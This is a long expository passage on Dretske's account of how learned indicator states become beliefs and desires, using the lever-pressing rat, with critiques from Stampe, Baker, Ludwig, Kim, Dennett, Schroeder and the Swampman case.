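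Sooner or later the rat happens to press while the light is on, and a pellet drops. C is present at that moment, but so are many other states, such as one that registers the hum of a fan. Suppose that early on the rat presses forty times, twenty of them with the light on, and that the fan runs half the time regardless of the light. C is present at all twenty presses that bring food and at none of the others. The fan state is present at about ten presses that bring food and about ten that don't. As training continues, reinforcement links C to pressing more strongly than it does the fan state.

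After training, the light produces C, and C makes the rat press. Dretske said that C has been recruited, meaning that learning has given it control over M because of what it indicates. C already indicated F before training, but he argued that recruitment makes indicating F its function, much as the strip got its function when the engineer wired it up.

C can therefore be wrong. Suppose someone later stimulates the rat's visual system in the dark and produces C. The rat presses the lever and gets nothing. C no longer indicates the light in these conditions, because C can now occur without the light, but it still has the function it acquired during training, so it represents the light as being on when it is off. On Dretske's view, C is a simple belief, or at least what he and his critics call a proto-belief. He took from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs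 are maps by which we steer, and C now helps to guide the rat's behavior.

The theory gives different answers to different questions about a later press:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the paw come down? | C set off activity in motor nerves, and the muscles contracted. |
| Why did the rat press at that moment? | The light came on and produced C. This is the triggering cause. |
| Why does C make the rat press, and not groom or do nothing? | During training, pressing while C was present brought food. This is part of the structuring cause. |
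| Why did C gain control of pressing, and not the state that registers the fan? | C indicated the light, and pressing brought food only when the light was on. |

Dretske wanted the last answer because it cites a relation between C and the world. The glass breaks at a certain pitch whatever words the soprano has sung in the past, whereas C controls the rat's paw only because of what C indicated.

The process that strengthens connections responds only to which cells were active when the food came, but C was active at the right times because it indicated the light. This relation therefore helped C gain control of the lever, even if the rat's brain had no access to it. If C had come and gone at random, or if food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained that control. Lockery and Stich make a similar point with two genetically identical rats, only one of which presses when the light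 goes on. A neuroscientist could find the difference in their circuits, but to explain how it arose, she would have to describe what each rat had been through.

The account so far does not explain why a pellet reinforces anything. Dretske used desire to explain that. The account also assumes that C is about the light, but C indicates other things too, such as that a press will now bring food. Stich asked why C's function should not be to indicate one of those.

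### Why moths, thermostats and plants have no beliefs

When a noctuid moth hears the high-pitched cries of a hunting bat, it flies away. An internal state of the moth indicates the cries and causes the flight. Young explains that Dretske rejected the idea that evolution recruited this state much as training recruits C in the rat. Dretske accepted that the moth's state has the function of indicating the cries and so represents them. But he denied that it is a belief, because in his view its meaning does not help to explain why this moth behaves as it does.

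He compares natural selection to choosing friends. Suppose that all my friends drink martinis. To explain why they do, I have to tell you something about them, but to explain why I have only martini drinkers as friends, I have to tell you something about myself, perhaps that I avoid everyone else. Similarly, natural selection explains why the surviving moths are ones that flee from bats, but any one of them flees because its genes built it that way. That moth would have had the same wiring even if all the bats had died out the night before it hatched. In the trained rat, by contrast, the connection exists because C indicated the light during that rat's own life.

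Dretske also thought that evolved reflexes are too insensitive to their results to count as action for a reason. A blowfly drinks sugar water whenever it detects some, even after the drink has made it sick. A blue jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly learns from this and avoids monarchs afterwards.

The jay is more flexible than the fly, but it is less clear why the process that connects C to M has to take place within one lifetime. Dennett challenged this requirement on the grounds that evolution can also favour a connection because of what a state indicates. Dretske's answer depends on the claim that selection explains facts about populations and not about individuals.

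The requirement also excludes thermostats, since the only beliefs that help to explain their wiring are the engineer's.

Plants are a less secure case. Dretske counted some of what plants do, such as opening their flowers, as behaviour in his broad sense, but he denied them beliefs because he took their responses to be products of evolution, like the moth's. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had trained plants to grow towards a breeze by first pairing the breeze with light, but Kasey Markel found no such effect in a larger experiment in 2020. Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, sees growing evidence that plants can learn but notes that whether they have cognition at all remains contested. If plants do learn in this way, Dretske would have to credit them with something like beliefs or require more than learning for belief.

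### Checking the scheme against a sea slug

The theory assumes that nervous systems have identifiable states that indicate conditions in the world and parts that produce particular movements, and that learning connects them selectively. In 1989 Lockery and Stich compared these assumptions with what neuroscientists then knew. Studies of touch and vision had already found cells whose activity varies with particular stimuli, and other studies had shown that stimulating certain regions of the brain and spinal cord can produce twitches, scratches and blinks. The harder question was how learning connects such cells to the regions that produce movement.

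Neuroscientists knew very little about how operant conditioning works in nerve cells, so Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied, in which meat powder follows a bell whatever the dog does. Their main example was *Aplysia*, a sea slug. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in its gill. More than twenty sensory neurons in the siphon respond to touch in different places and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. A shock to the tail makes the slug pull in its gill much harder.

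Experimenters activated one of the slug's sensory neurons together with a tail shock and another without it. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to the neuron paired with the shock, but not to the other. Later work traced the change to the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. In Dretske's terms, the slug had several Cs, each indicating a touch in a different place, and learning had strengthened the link from the C paired with the shock.

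Training only strengthened one of the existing connections, whereas an electrician who connects a thermostat to a furnace adds a new one. Lockery and Stich argued, reasonably, that this difference doesn't matter to Dretske's account. Dretske wants to explain why this C gained control and another didn't, and the explanation still depends on what each of them indicated.

Their use of classical conditioning matters more. They argued that it resembles operant conditioning in the relevant way, since in both cases the indicator that gains control is the one whose condition accompanies the reinforcing event. But the shock reaches the slug whether or not it pulls in its gill, so no consequence of the movement strengthens anything. The shock also already produces this movement, whereas food can strengthen many different acts. The slug experiments support Dretske's claim that learning can select among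 indicators, but they don't show that the results of an animal's own behaviour determine which indicator is selected, which is the role reinforcement plays in the rat example.

Lockery and Stich were much less impressed with the theory as an account of human belief. Dretske thought that human beliefs differ from the rat's mainly in belonging to a much larger network. Lockery and Stich replied that human beliefs are far more specific than any state that gets its content from indication. A person can believe one of two logically equivalent claims without believing the other, if she hasn't noticed that they are equivalent. Yet any state that indicates one also indicates the other. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond although he can't tell diamonds from fakes. If nothing in Fred occurs only in the presence of diamonds, it is hard to see which indicator learning could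 have recruited to give him that belief.

They concluded that Dretske had explained "beliefs of only the crudest sort". But they thought he had found a useful way to explain what animals do, using both their circuits and the history that shaped those circuits. They thought only further research could settle whether such explanations also need to credit the animal with beliefs.

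## 1988 to 1990: how learning could turn an internal state into a desire

The state C gained control of the rat's lever press because pressing in the light brought food. But food does not always reinforce behavior. Meehl's Martian found that sunflower seeds had almost no effect on a rat that had eaten recently. In chapter 5 of *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske argued that the internal condition that makes food reinforcing is a simple kind of desire.

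While a rat is in this condition (D), the reinforcer (R) strengthens the movements that produce R. At other times R has little or no effect. A creature in D is receptive to R, as a hungry rat is to food and a thirsty rat is to water. According to Ludwig, Dretske identified a pure desire for R with the tendency to link an indicator to a movement when the movement results in R. The desire is pure because it does not depend on a belief that R will lead to something else.

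### What hunger adds to the light

Suppose that early in training a rat presses the lever 80 times, 40 while hungry and 40 after a large meal. In each condition the light is on for 20 of the presses, and each of those 20 brings a pellet.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 20 presses, each followed by a pellet that strengthens pressing | 20 presses, no pellet |
| Sated | 20 presses, each followed by a pellet that strengthens nothing | 20 presses, no pellet |

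C, which indicates the light, is present at forty presses, but food strengthens only twenty of these. The same is true of D. The two states occur together at exactly the twenty presses that food strengthens. Learning therefore recruits D along with C, and each becomes a partial cause of pressing. This could work in a brain if both states had some influence over the paw but neither could reach the threshold for moving it alone.

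After training, a hungry rat presses when the light comes on. A sated rat also sees the light, so C occurs, but the rat doesn't press. A hungry rat doesn't press in the dark either. Fred's belief about the beer and his desire for a drink likewise produce action only together.

A rat that has learned to press the lever for food could also be trained to pull a chain that delivers water when the light is on. When the light comes on, the rat then presses the lever if it is hungry and pulls the chain if it is thirsty. C is the same both times, so it can't explain the difference, but D can help explain it. Hunger leads the rat to press the lever because pressing it brought food, and food reinforces behaviour when the rat is hungry. An anatomist could trace the nerves from the rat's hunger to its paw and still not know why they led to pressing rather than pulling. On Dretske's view, part of the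 reason is that D is a desire for food, so this fact is part of the structuring cause, as is the fact that C indicates the light.

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that hunger matters while the rat is learning. Skinner thought it might matter mainly afterwards, when the animal does what it has learned. If so, pellets would strengthen pressing in a sated rat too, although the rat wouldn't show it until it was hungry again. This would be awkward for Dretske, who wants to explain what D makes the rat do by what D makes reinforcing, and so needs one state to have both effects. Experimenters who train and test only hungry animals can't tell whether one state has both.

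### Wanting food without representing it

On Dretske's definition, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. D doesn't indicate food, because rats are often hungry when there is no food around. So D doesn't represent food, although it is a desire for food. It is directed at food because food is what reinforces the rat's behaviour while D is present.

Dretske therefore gave beliefs and desires different relations to their objects, which explains part of their difference in direction of fit. C fails to perform its function if it occurs in the dark, but D may still be working properly when no food arrives and the rat stays hungry.

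D presumably indicates something, such as a shortage of energy, but it matters to learning because it makes food reinforcing, whereas C matters because of its relation to the light. A critic might object that learning recruits D for what it indicates too, since pressing gets stronger only when the rat is short of energy, just as it gets stronger only when the light is on. D would then look like a belief about the rat's own body. But suppose a drug abolishes hunger in a rat that is still short of energy. The pellet still drops, but it no longer reinforces anything. If the drug instead abolishes C while the light is on, the pellet strengthens pressing as usual, though C can no longer gain control of it.

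A rat can thus want food without being able to think about food. That may be right for rats, but it leaves out Fred's ability to picture his drink, recognise it and plan how to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske did not offer a complete theory of desire. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder later developed one from Dretske's idea by adding a role for representations. For Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward.

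### From pure desires to derived ones

Much of what Fred wants in a day, such as to open a fridge he has never seen before, has never reinforced anything he did. These desires are derived, and they let a creature with a few pure desires want many things, provided it has beliefs about what leads to what.

But it is not obvious how reinforcement could produce a desire that works like this. Ludwig argues that no belief or desire has a fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, hit you or plot against you, depending on what else I believe and want. Fred's desire for beer can send him to the fridge, to a shop or to a neighbour's door. If a desire is only a tendency to link an indicator with the movement that brought R, it explains why he repeats that movement but not why he does something new.

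Ludwig considers the natural repair that learning recruits a state for a flexible role, so that what it causes depends on what other states are present. He doubts that reinforcement can do this. The right response to one belief depends on the contents of the others, and therefore on how all of them relate to things in the world. But a reinforcer acts on the nervous system where it arrives. A pellet has the same effect on the rat's mouth and stomach whatever the rat's other states indicate about distant things.

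This shows that simple reinforcement can't be the full explanation, but it could still be the first part of one. If learning has already given a rat a state that indicates where food is, and another that makes it approach food, a separate mechanism might combine them to guide the rat along a new route. The law of effect alone wouldn't explain that mechanism, but Tolman and Honzik's experiment suggests that rats have something like it. Dretske (1996) replied to a similar complaint from the philosopher Andrew Melnyk in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*. He admitted that he had not extended his account to novel behaviour, but denied that this was impossible, and said that chapter 6 of his book had been about exactly this.

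*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related difficulty. It grants that Dretske may have explained individual pieces of behaviour, but argues that his theory has trouble with extended sequences in which each step contributes to a goal. If Fred looks for his keys, drives to a shop and queues at the till, the search for the keys makes sense only as part of a trip to buy beer. Reinforcing each step separately would not explain why he abandons the whole sequence when a friend arrives with a crate of beer.

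Some desires are neither pure in Dretske's sense nor plainly derived. A woman may want to be cremated, and not because she thinks it will get her anything else. Her cremation can't reinforce anything she does, since she will be dead. In 1991 the philosopher Jamie Whyte proposed a way to explain such desires, starting from an account of basic desires much like Dretske's. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, illustrates the basic account with a desire for chocolate. I want chocolate, go to the fridge and get some. Getting the chocolate ends the desire and makes me more likely to go to the fridge the next time I have it. On this account, the desire is for chocolate because getting chocolate has these two effects.

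Both halves of this account are needed. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever ends it, but a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. Drinking the sour milk does not make anyone more likely to drink it again the next time they are hungry.

Whyte then proposed to work outwards from the basic desires:

1. The effects of success fix what the basic desires are for.
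2. A belief is true in just those conditions in which the actions it helps to cause would satisfy the desires behind them. So the basic desires fix what some beliefs are about.
3. Any other desire is for whatever its actions would be guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs guiding them were true. So those beliefs fix what the remaining desires are for.

A woman who wants to be cremated might write instructions and pay an undertaker. If all the beliefs behind these actions are true, she will be cremated. So cremation is what she wants, even though it never reinforced anything.

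Chandler argues that the second step fails. My belief that there is chocolate in the fridge can combine with my desire to eat it, but also with a desire to hide it from my children. Whyte's rule for beliefs refers to every desire a belief can combine with, so we can't say what the belief is about until we know what all those desires are for. If the belief combines only with the basic desire, we can work out its content, but then it can't help us work out what any other desire is for. Chandler also doubts the third step, because true beliefs guarantee more than the person cares about. If I go to the fridge with true beliefs, its door will certainly open, but I may not care about that.

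Dretske can avoid the problem with the second step because, in his theory, a belief gets its content from what it indicated while learning was recruiting it, not from the contents of desires. He could therefore go straight to the third step. But Lockery and Stich had argued that indication gives only crude contents, and nobody has ever had an internal state that indicated their own cremation. A theory built this way would have the right structure for human desires but not enough contents to account for them.

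### Did the rat want food all along?

On Dretske's definition, a hungry rat that has never seen a lever already has a pure desire for food, because if it pressed a lever and got a pellet, the pellet would strengthen the pressing. Training connects that desire to the lever but doesn't create it, just as driving lessons don't create a desire to get to work. In fact, training couldn't have created it, because the pellets would not have trained the rat without D. Earlier training can't explain the desire either, because whatever reinforced the rat's behaviour then also needed a state in which it could do so. This is the causal form of the circularity worry, and Dretske's own definition seems to commit him to it.

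A defender could change the definition so that receptivity alone is not a desire. Photographic film darkens in light without wanting light, and a hungry rat's nervous system need not want food to change when food arrives. Natural selection could have produced this receptivity, as Dennett suggested, but D would become a desire only when learning gave it control over a movement because the movement brought food. Dretske said something similar about C, which indicates the light before training but is not a belief until learning recruits it.

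Dretske's account implies that a hungry animal that has not yet learned any way of getting food does not want food. A newborn rat sucks without having to learn how, but Dretske did not count inborn responses as actions done for reasons, so its sucking would not show that it wanted milk. After its first few successful meals, its hunger would have become a desire, even though it might feel just the same. This is odd, but it may be tolerable because few animals go long without learning a way to get food.

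Dretske also cannot easily say that receptivity has no goal before learning. He accepted that the moth's inborn state represents the cries of bats. Natural selection presumably favoured hunger because it gets animals fed. If an evolved function is enough for the moth's state to represent something, it should be enough for hunger to be directed at food. Dretske could still say that hunger isn't a desire until its goal helps to explain what this particular animal does, just as he said that the moth's state is not a belief. But on that view the goal comes from evolution, and learning only gives it a role in explaining the animal's behaviour.

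The alternative is to agree that the rat wanted food all along. Reinforcement would explain how the desire came to move the rat's paw, and something else would explain why the rat has the desire. This is the more natural reading of Dretske. His book's subtitle was *Reasons in a World of Causes*, and he was trying to explain how reasons affect behaviour, which doesn't require saying where every reason comes from. Another advantage of this reading is that if D is a desire for food before it controls any movement, that fact can help explain how D gained control.

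But if receptivity is enough for desire, desires are too easy to have. The rats that Olds and Milner fitted with electrodes were receptive to an electric current as soon as the surgery was over, since current would have strengthened whatever produced it. On this view, they wanted the current before they had ever felt it. Similarly, anyone who would take to gambling after a single win would already want to gamble, even if she had never heard of it. More plausibly, the rats and the gambler acquire these desires when they first experience the current or a win and like it.

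Explaining reinforcement by desire may also be empty. If a desire for food is just a state in which food reinforces, then "food reinforced the pressing because the rat wanted food" means only that food reinforced the pressing because the rat was in a state in which food reinforces. Chomsky made the same complaint about drives that psychologists infer from learning. The explanation avoids this problem if D is a particular bodily state that an experimenter can identify in another way, such as by how long ago the rat ate. It then attributes the effect to one identifiable state without showing how that state produces it, as in Meehl's example of the spring behind the door.

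The word "reward" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*, the 2004 book in which Schroeder set out his theory, points out that in ordinary speech we call something a reward only if someone deserves it, or has at least knowingly worked towards it. In learning theory, a reward is just a reinforcer. Schroeder treats the two as one, and reasons that since a reward is something one desires, a theory of reinforcement will reveal what desire is. But a pellet can be a reward in the ordinary sense only if the rat already had a goal, and calling it a reward in the learning-theory sense doesn't show that desire is involved.

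Neither way of answering the worry handles both hunger and the electrodes well. One could combine them by using a state's evolved function to determine whether it is a desire before any learning. Hunger would be a desire for food from the start, because natural selection shaped it to get animals fed. Natural selection did not shape rats' brains to seek current from an electrode, so the state that makes current reinforcing would become a desire for current only when learning gave it control over lever pressing. On this view, reinforcement can give a creature a new goal. The view departs from Dretske's definition, and it needs an account of evolved functions that he applied mainly to indicators.

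### Stampe and the 1990 symposium

In June 1990, *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on Dretske's book. Stich wrote about belief, and said the prospect of answers from Dretske himself had tempted him to concentrate on the points he found least clear. Dennis Stampe's "Desires as Reasons" and Michael Bratman's "Dretske's Desires" were about desire. Dretske replied in "Reply to Reviewers" (1990).

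Ludwig cites Stampe's paper for a doubt that would remain even if Dretske had explained perfectly how D comes to move the rat. When we give someone's reasons, we explain why she acted and also show what counted in favour of the action from her point of view. Davidson called this rationalising the action. If Fred tells us that he went to the kitchen because he wanted a drink, we understand why going seemed worthwhile to him. It is less clear that we would understand this if he told us only that he was in a state in which drinks strengthen the behaviour that produces them.

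Suppose that near misses on a slot machine strengthen a gambler's tendency to play. By Dretske's definition, she has a pure desire for near misses while she is in D, the state that gives them this effect. But she may find nothing desirable in a near miss, and might be annoyed to learn that near misses were what kept her at the machine. The explanation in terms of D would be correct, but it wouldn't state her reason for playing.

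In Stampe's own theory of desire, wanting something is like perceiving it as good, which is different from judging it to be good. As the encyclopedia explains, Stampe thought that someone can consistently say that a thing is good but doesn't seem good to her, as when she knows she ought to want to exercise and doesn't. But she can't consistently say that she wants it although it doesn't seem good to her in any way. A desire gives her an apparent reason, much as seeing a cat gives her an apparent reason to believe a cat is there. On this theory, the gambler doesn't want near misses because they don't seem good to her.

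A defender of Dretske can argue that even the rat acts rationally. The rat has a state that registers the light (C) and another that is for food (D), and pressing gets food when the light is on, so pressing is sensible given C and D. This argument leaves out any reason to want food in the first place. Many philosophers think none is needed, because a desire for something for its own sake has no further justification. The gambler is still a problem for them if they accept Dretske's definition, since by that definition she has a desire that she would not recognise as hers.

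Stampe's theory has the opposite problem with rats. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but as the encyclopedia notes, they don't seem to represent anything as good, even in the way perception might. If rats can want things without representing them as good, it is hard to see why people can't.

Young goes further than Stampe's doubt requires. She holds that serving as a basis for action is essential to what a belief or desire is about, and that no structure of causes, including Dretske's, can produce this aboutness. But the gambler's case shows only that a state can make an outcome reinforcing without giving its owner a reason to pursue it. A richer arrangement of causes, including more of the gambler's other beliefs and desires, might still supply such a reason.

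## 1990 to 2014: can a learned function explain what an animal does now?

Stampe doubted that Dretske's explanations show what counted in favour of an action. Other critics doubted that they work even as causal explanations. Suppose an experimenter starts training a rat on Monday, and by Friday the rat presses the lever whenever the light comes on. C, the state that registers the light, already indicated it before Monday. By Friday C also has the function of indicating the light, which on Dretske's theory makes it a simple belief. But C acquired this function by gaining control of the rat's paw, so it is hard to see how the function could explain why C gained control.

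### The function arrives too late

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made this objection in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991). As Richardson (1996) explains in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, she argued that Dretske had to accept two claims:

- C has its meaning because C has a certain role in producing behaviour.
- C has that role because of its meaning.

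If Dretske gives up the second claim, meaning makes no difference to what the rat does, and his book was meant to explain how it could. If he gives up the first, he needs another account of where the meaning comes from. Dretske wrote that C acquires its meaning "at the very moment" when its indicating the light comes to explain something. But two things that happen at the same time still can't each be the reason for the other. Baker also found that Dretske was inconsistent about why C means something. He sometimes wrote that C means it because C has the function of indicating it, and sometimes merely because C indicates it.

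Ludwig turned the objection into a short formal argument. When someone asks why you opened the window, you answer "because I wanted some fresh air and thought that opening it would help". Whatever a theory says a belief is should therefore make sense after the word "because". On Dretske's theory, C represents the light if C came to cause some movement because it indicated the light. Ludwig uses four letters:

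- A: C causes lever pressing.
- B: C causes some bodily movement.
- D: C indicated the light.
- E: B because D. (This is Dretske's definition of C's representing the light.)

The argument then has five steps:

1. Whatever explains A also explains B, since pressing a lever is a bodily movement.
2. A because E. (This is Dretske's claim that C's content explains the pressing.)
3. So B because E.
4. E is the fact that B because D.
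5. So B because (B because D).

Ludwig calls the last line nonsense. If it is true, D explains B, but then the explanation of B is D itself, not the further fact that D explains B. Similarly, if a house burned down because of a short circuit, it didn't burn down because a short circuit explains why it burned down.

Step 1 is doubtful as a general rule. Fred's liking red may explain why he bought a red car without explaining why he bought a car. Ludwig also goes too far in concluding that facts about what explains what never explain anything themselves. For example, the fact that a machine is running again because of an engineer's repair might explain why her firm promoted her. The promotion comes after the repair and is not part of it. In the rat's case, however, the fact that is supposed to explain C's control of the paw includes C's having gained that control, so Dretske's problem remains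 even if Ludwig's proof has a flaw.

Dretske could avoid this problem by saying that C represents the light simply because it indicated the light in the past. But then smoke, tree rings and nearly everything else that has lasted for a while would also represent what they once indicated. Ludwig argues that the definition of representation either mentions recruitment, and then can't explain it, or leaves recruitment out and implies that almost everything has content.

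### Three replies

When Ludwig read an early version of his paper at a conference in 1991, Dretske replied that a belief's content points to the real cause without being that cause. Similarly, a sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so being sunburnt can't have made someone's skin red, but calling the redness a sunburn identifies the sun as the cause. Ludwig found the reply implausible and asked why people wouldn't just cite what C used to indicate. A reasonable answer is that people often know what someone believes but hardly ever know how her nervous system came to be connected. With his reply, however, Dretske concedes that C's past indication, not its meaning, affected the rat's wiring.

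That concession may not be very damaging. C's relation to the light did affect the rat, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words, which made no difference. But that relation is indication, which can't be wrong the way a belief can, so it is not yet what Dretske called meaning. As Richardson points out, defenders who rely on past indication have given up Baker's second claim without saying so.

Dretske also suggested, in answer to Baker, that the role that gives C its meaning might be different from the role that its meaning explains. Suppose that in the second week the experimenter disconnects the lever, and the rat learns to pull a chain when the same light comes on. C already has the function of indicating the light, so citing that function to explain the chain-pulling is not circular. But the function seems to add nothing to the explanation. Food strengthens the link between C and pulling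 because C is active when pulling brings food. In a rat that had never learned to press a lever, C would have no function yet, and food would strengthen the link for the same reason.

Richardson's own solution is that C can have a function before it controls any movement. Human babies are born with far more connections between nerve cells than they will keep. The brain tends to preserve those that carry signals and eliminate the rest. Richardson argues that this gives the surviving indicators a "standby function" of carrying information until the animal needs it. He imagines that tree frogs startle a sloth several times, and its brain forms a stable state that indicates them. Tree frogs are neither useful nor dangerous to the sloth, and the state may never affect what it does. On Richardson's view, the state still represents tree frogs, so it already has its meaning if learning later recruits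 it to control a movement.

This removes the circularity, and it fits the rats that learned Tolman and Honzik's maze before there was any food in it. However, Richardson also needs the standby function to cause the later recruitment, and he supposes that more sophisticated brain systems select states because they already have a function. Ordinary reinforcement doesn't select states this way, so the comparison with the untrained rat is a problem here too. The proposal also makes reinforcement less important, because the sloth's state gets its content from being used, not from anything good that happened when the sloth acted on it.

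Ludwig thought that similar criticisms would apply to Dretske's account of desire, but whether they do depends on how we read the account. If a hungry rat wants food before it has learned any way of getting it, then D, the state that makes food reinforcing, is a desire before training begins. D can then help to explain the training without circularity, though on this reading the explanation may be empty.

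### Kim and the neural history of the rat

Even if past indication explains the wiring, neuroscientists may have a rival explanation of it. Dretske left the triggering causes of a press to them and looked for reasons among the structuring causes. But each pellet changed the rat's brain by physical means. A scientist who had recorded every cell throughout the week could explain the new connection by listing which cells were active when each pellet arrived, without mentioning what any of them indicated. Ludwig concludes that even with the two kinds of cause distinguished, explanations by reasons still compete with neural ones, but over the effects of the training instead of Friday's press.

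Ludwig cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim for the general form of this problem. In *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, Kim treats Dretske's question as one instance of the broader question of how anything mental can cause anything physical. Kim argued elsewhere that we should not accept two complete and independent explanations of the same thing. There are exceptions, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either alone would have killed him, but it would be strange if every human action were like that.

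The important word is "independent". A desk holds up a computer because the desk is solid. A physicist could instead cite the electrical forces between the two surfaces. Ludwig points out that these explanations don't compete, since the desk's microscopic structure explains why it is solid. He thinks reasons must depend on the brain in a similar way. Dretske could try to say the same about the rat. The cells that make up C were active at the rewarded presses because the light was on, so the scientist's list and the claim that C indicated the light describe the same process. The comparison is imperfect, though, because whether a desk is solid depends on what is inside it, while what C indicates depends partly on a lamp outside the rat.

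In replies to his critics in 1991, Dretske acknowledged that *Explaining Behavior* had not clearly separated two problems. One is whether beliefs can still explain behavior if there is a complete neural explanation. The other is how a belief's meaning can affect the body if it depends on things outside the head. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second problem, where he has more to offer, since C would not have gained control of the lever if food had not depended on the light. Ludwig complains that the book was plainly written to answer the first problem, and that it gives no other reason to think that meaning depends on anything outside the brain.

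Dretske restated the distinction between triggering and structuring causes in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004). *Structural causation and psychological explanation* defends the related view that mental causes are structural, and argues that philosophers who identify them with the physical mechanisms behind bodily movements have confused actions with movements. This view helps only if neuroscientists can explain why the paw moved but not how the rat came to have a brain in which light moves the paw.

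### One belief and many actions

Ludwig's other main objection is that no belief has a fixed effect on behaviour, as his example of the insult showed. Suppose a man learned as a boy to hit people who insulted him, because hitting made them stop. That history might explain why he throws a punch today. Next week he believes someone else has insulted him, and he writes to that person's employer. Nothing in his past connected the belief with writing letters. On Dretske's account, the content of the belief explains the punch but not the letter, although "he thought he had been insulted" seems to explain both equally well.

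Describing the behaviour more broadly only postpones the problem. "Retaliating" covers both the punch and the letter, but not the man's decision a week later to forgive. The only description sure to cover everything is "whatever this belief causes", and reinforcement can't select a state for causing whatever it causes.

Learning also could not deal with each combination separately. If thirty other beliefs and desires affect what the man does about an insult, and each can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, or more than a billion. At one trial a second, trying them all once would take about 34 years. Animals carry over what they learn to similar situations, which greatly reduces the number of combinations they have to try. But the situations in which the man should write a letter may look and sound nothing alike. They are similar mainly in what he believes about them,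 as Dennett noted of the man who hands over his wallet.

Long sequences of behaviour raise the same difficulty. *Content, intention, and explanation* distinguishes two ways in which the parts of a sequence can fit together, one of which is chaining. An experimenter can train a rat to pull a chain that turns on a light, and then to press a lever for food when the light is on. Pulling the chain produces the signal for pressing the lever, so the match between the rat's habits and the box makes the whole performance orderly, even though the rat may have no plan.

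Other sequences don't work like this. A woman who is flying abroad on Friday pauses her newspaper delivery on Monday. Pausing it doesn't help her reach the airport, and it isn't the signal for anything she does on Friday. It makes sense only because she expects to be away. If this is her first such trip, no reward has ever followed the whole sequence.

Dretske's defenders can add a mechanism that plans, using what the animal has learned about what leads to what. Experiments on rats give some support to this. But a case that avoids one of the two objections still faces the other. When the insulted man writes his first angry letter, his belief has had its content for years, so using that content to explain the letter isn't circular. Yet learning never connected the belief to writing letters, so Dretske's explanation of the rat's behavior doesn't apply. Where learning did make the connection,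 as with the lever, the content came too late. To explain the letter by the belief's content, a defender would need to show why the planning mechanism treats that state as being about an insult, which Dretske's account of recruitment doesn't explain.

### Does a belief need a history?

If C's connection to the paw matters because it suits the rat's surroundings, one can ask why learning must have produced it. In *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), Dennett objects that evolution could also produce such a connection. Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dennett made the same point about design.

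A quick reason to require learning is that, without this requirement, thermostats and plants would count as acting on their thoughts. Dretske's plant example was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something in it must register the season. Butlin finds this reason unsatisfying. It could be strengthened by requiring that an agent have some independence from the information that went into making it, but he thinks a full justification would need more. A thermostat also has only one thing to do and one reason to do it, so it might be disqualified by this rigidity rather than by its lack of a training history.

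A better argument for learning comes from animals in which parts of the brain have taken on new uses. In *Monsters Among Us*, Timothy Schroeder describes experiments in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to parts of the brain that normally deal with sound or touch. The cortex connected to those parts developed a fairly regular map of the visual field, and the animals behaved as though they could see, if poorly. If evolution alone settles what brain states are about, then the states in a rewired ferret's auditory cortex are still about sounds, which is hard to believe when the animal is using them to see. A theory on which functions come from the individual's own life can treat those states as being about what the animal sees, provided that the reorganisation counts as learning of the relevant kind, which Schroeder leaves open.

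But he also has a case against requiring learning, in which a girl is born with her auditory cortex already arranged exactly as experience arranges it in a normal adult. Learning has nothing to correct, so it never selects this arrangement over others. A theory that makes such selection necessary for representation implies that she will never represent a sound, even though she answers when her parents call and grows up to enjoy concerts.

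In Ludwig's version, you become convinced that somebody, perhaps you yourself, has existed for exactly five minutes. You would still explain what this person did by citing reasons, such as that she crossed the room because she wanted the window open. Dretske would have to say that this explanation fails, since no learning recruited any of her states. Ludwig allows that she could have existed for thirty years instead, so long as she didn't acquire her dispositions by recruitment. He takes the case to show that when we ask why people do things, we aren't asking about their distant past. But he doesn't rest his argument on this case, and he admits that a critic may think it begs the question.

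Philosophers usually discuss a more colourful case, which Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact physical duplicate of a man. This duplicate, called Swampman, walks home, greets the man's friends and appears to remember his childhood. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Most people feel that he must have beliefs and desires, but Davidson disagreed, as have several philosophers who base mental content on function, including Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Karen Neander and Dretske.

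Lalor (1998) gives their two reasons in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. First, they are offering a theory of what content is in the actual world, not an analysis of what people mean by "belief", and intuitions about a wildly improbable case are weak evidence against such a theory. Second, a belief has to be able to be wrong. Suppose a man has a heart attack and his duplicate forms in the swamp at that moment, clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing to do what it is supposed to do, but the duplicate's heart isn't supposed to do anything, because nobody designed it and nothing selected hearts like it for pumping blood. If the same is true of everything else in Swampman, then none of his states can be wrong, so none of them are beliefs.

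This position is consistent, and anyone who explains error by history has to take it seriously. But it creates a problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that beliefs explain behaviour. Fred and Swampman are identical cell for cell and behave the same way, though only Fred has beliefs. Whatever makes Swampman walk to the fridge would seem to be enough to make Fred walk there too. Dretske must answer that Fred's walk can also be explained by how he came to be wired as he is, while the only explanation for Swampman's wiring is the lightning that created him.

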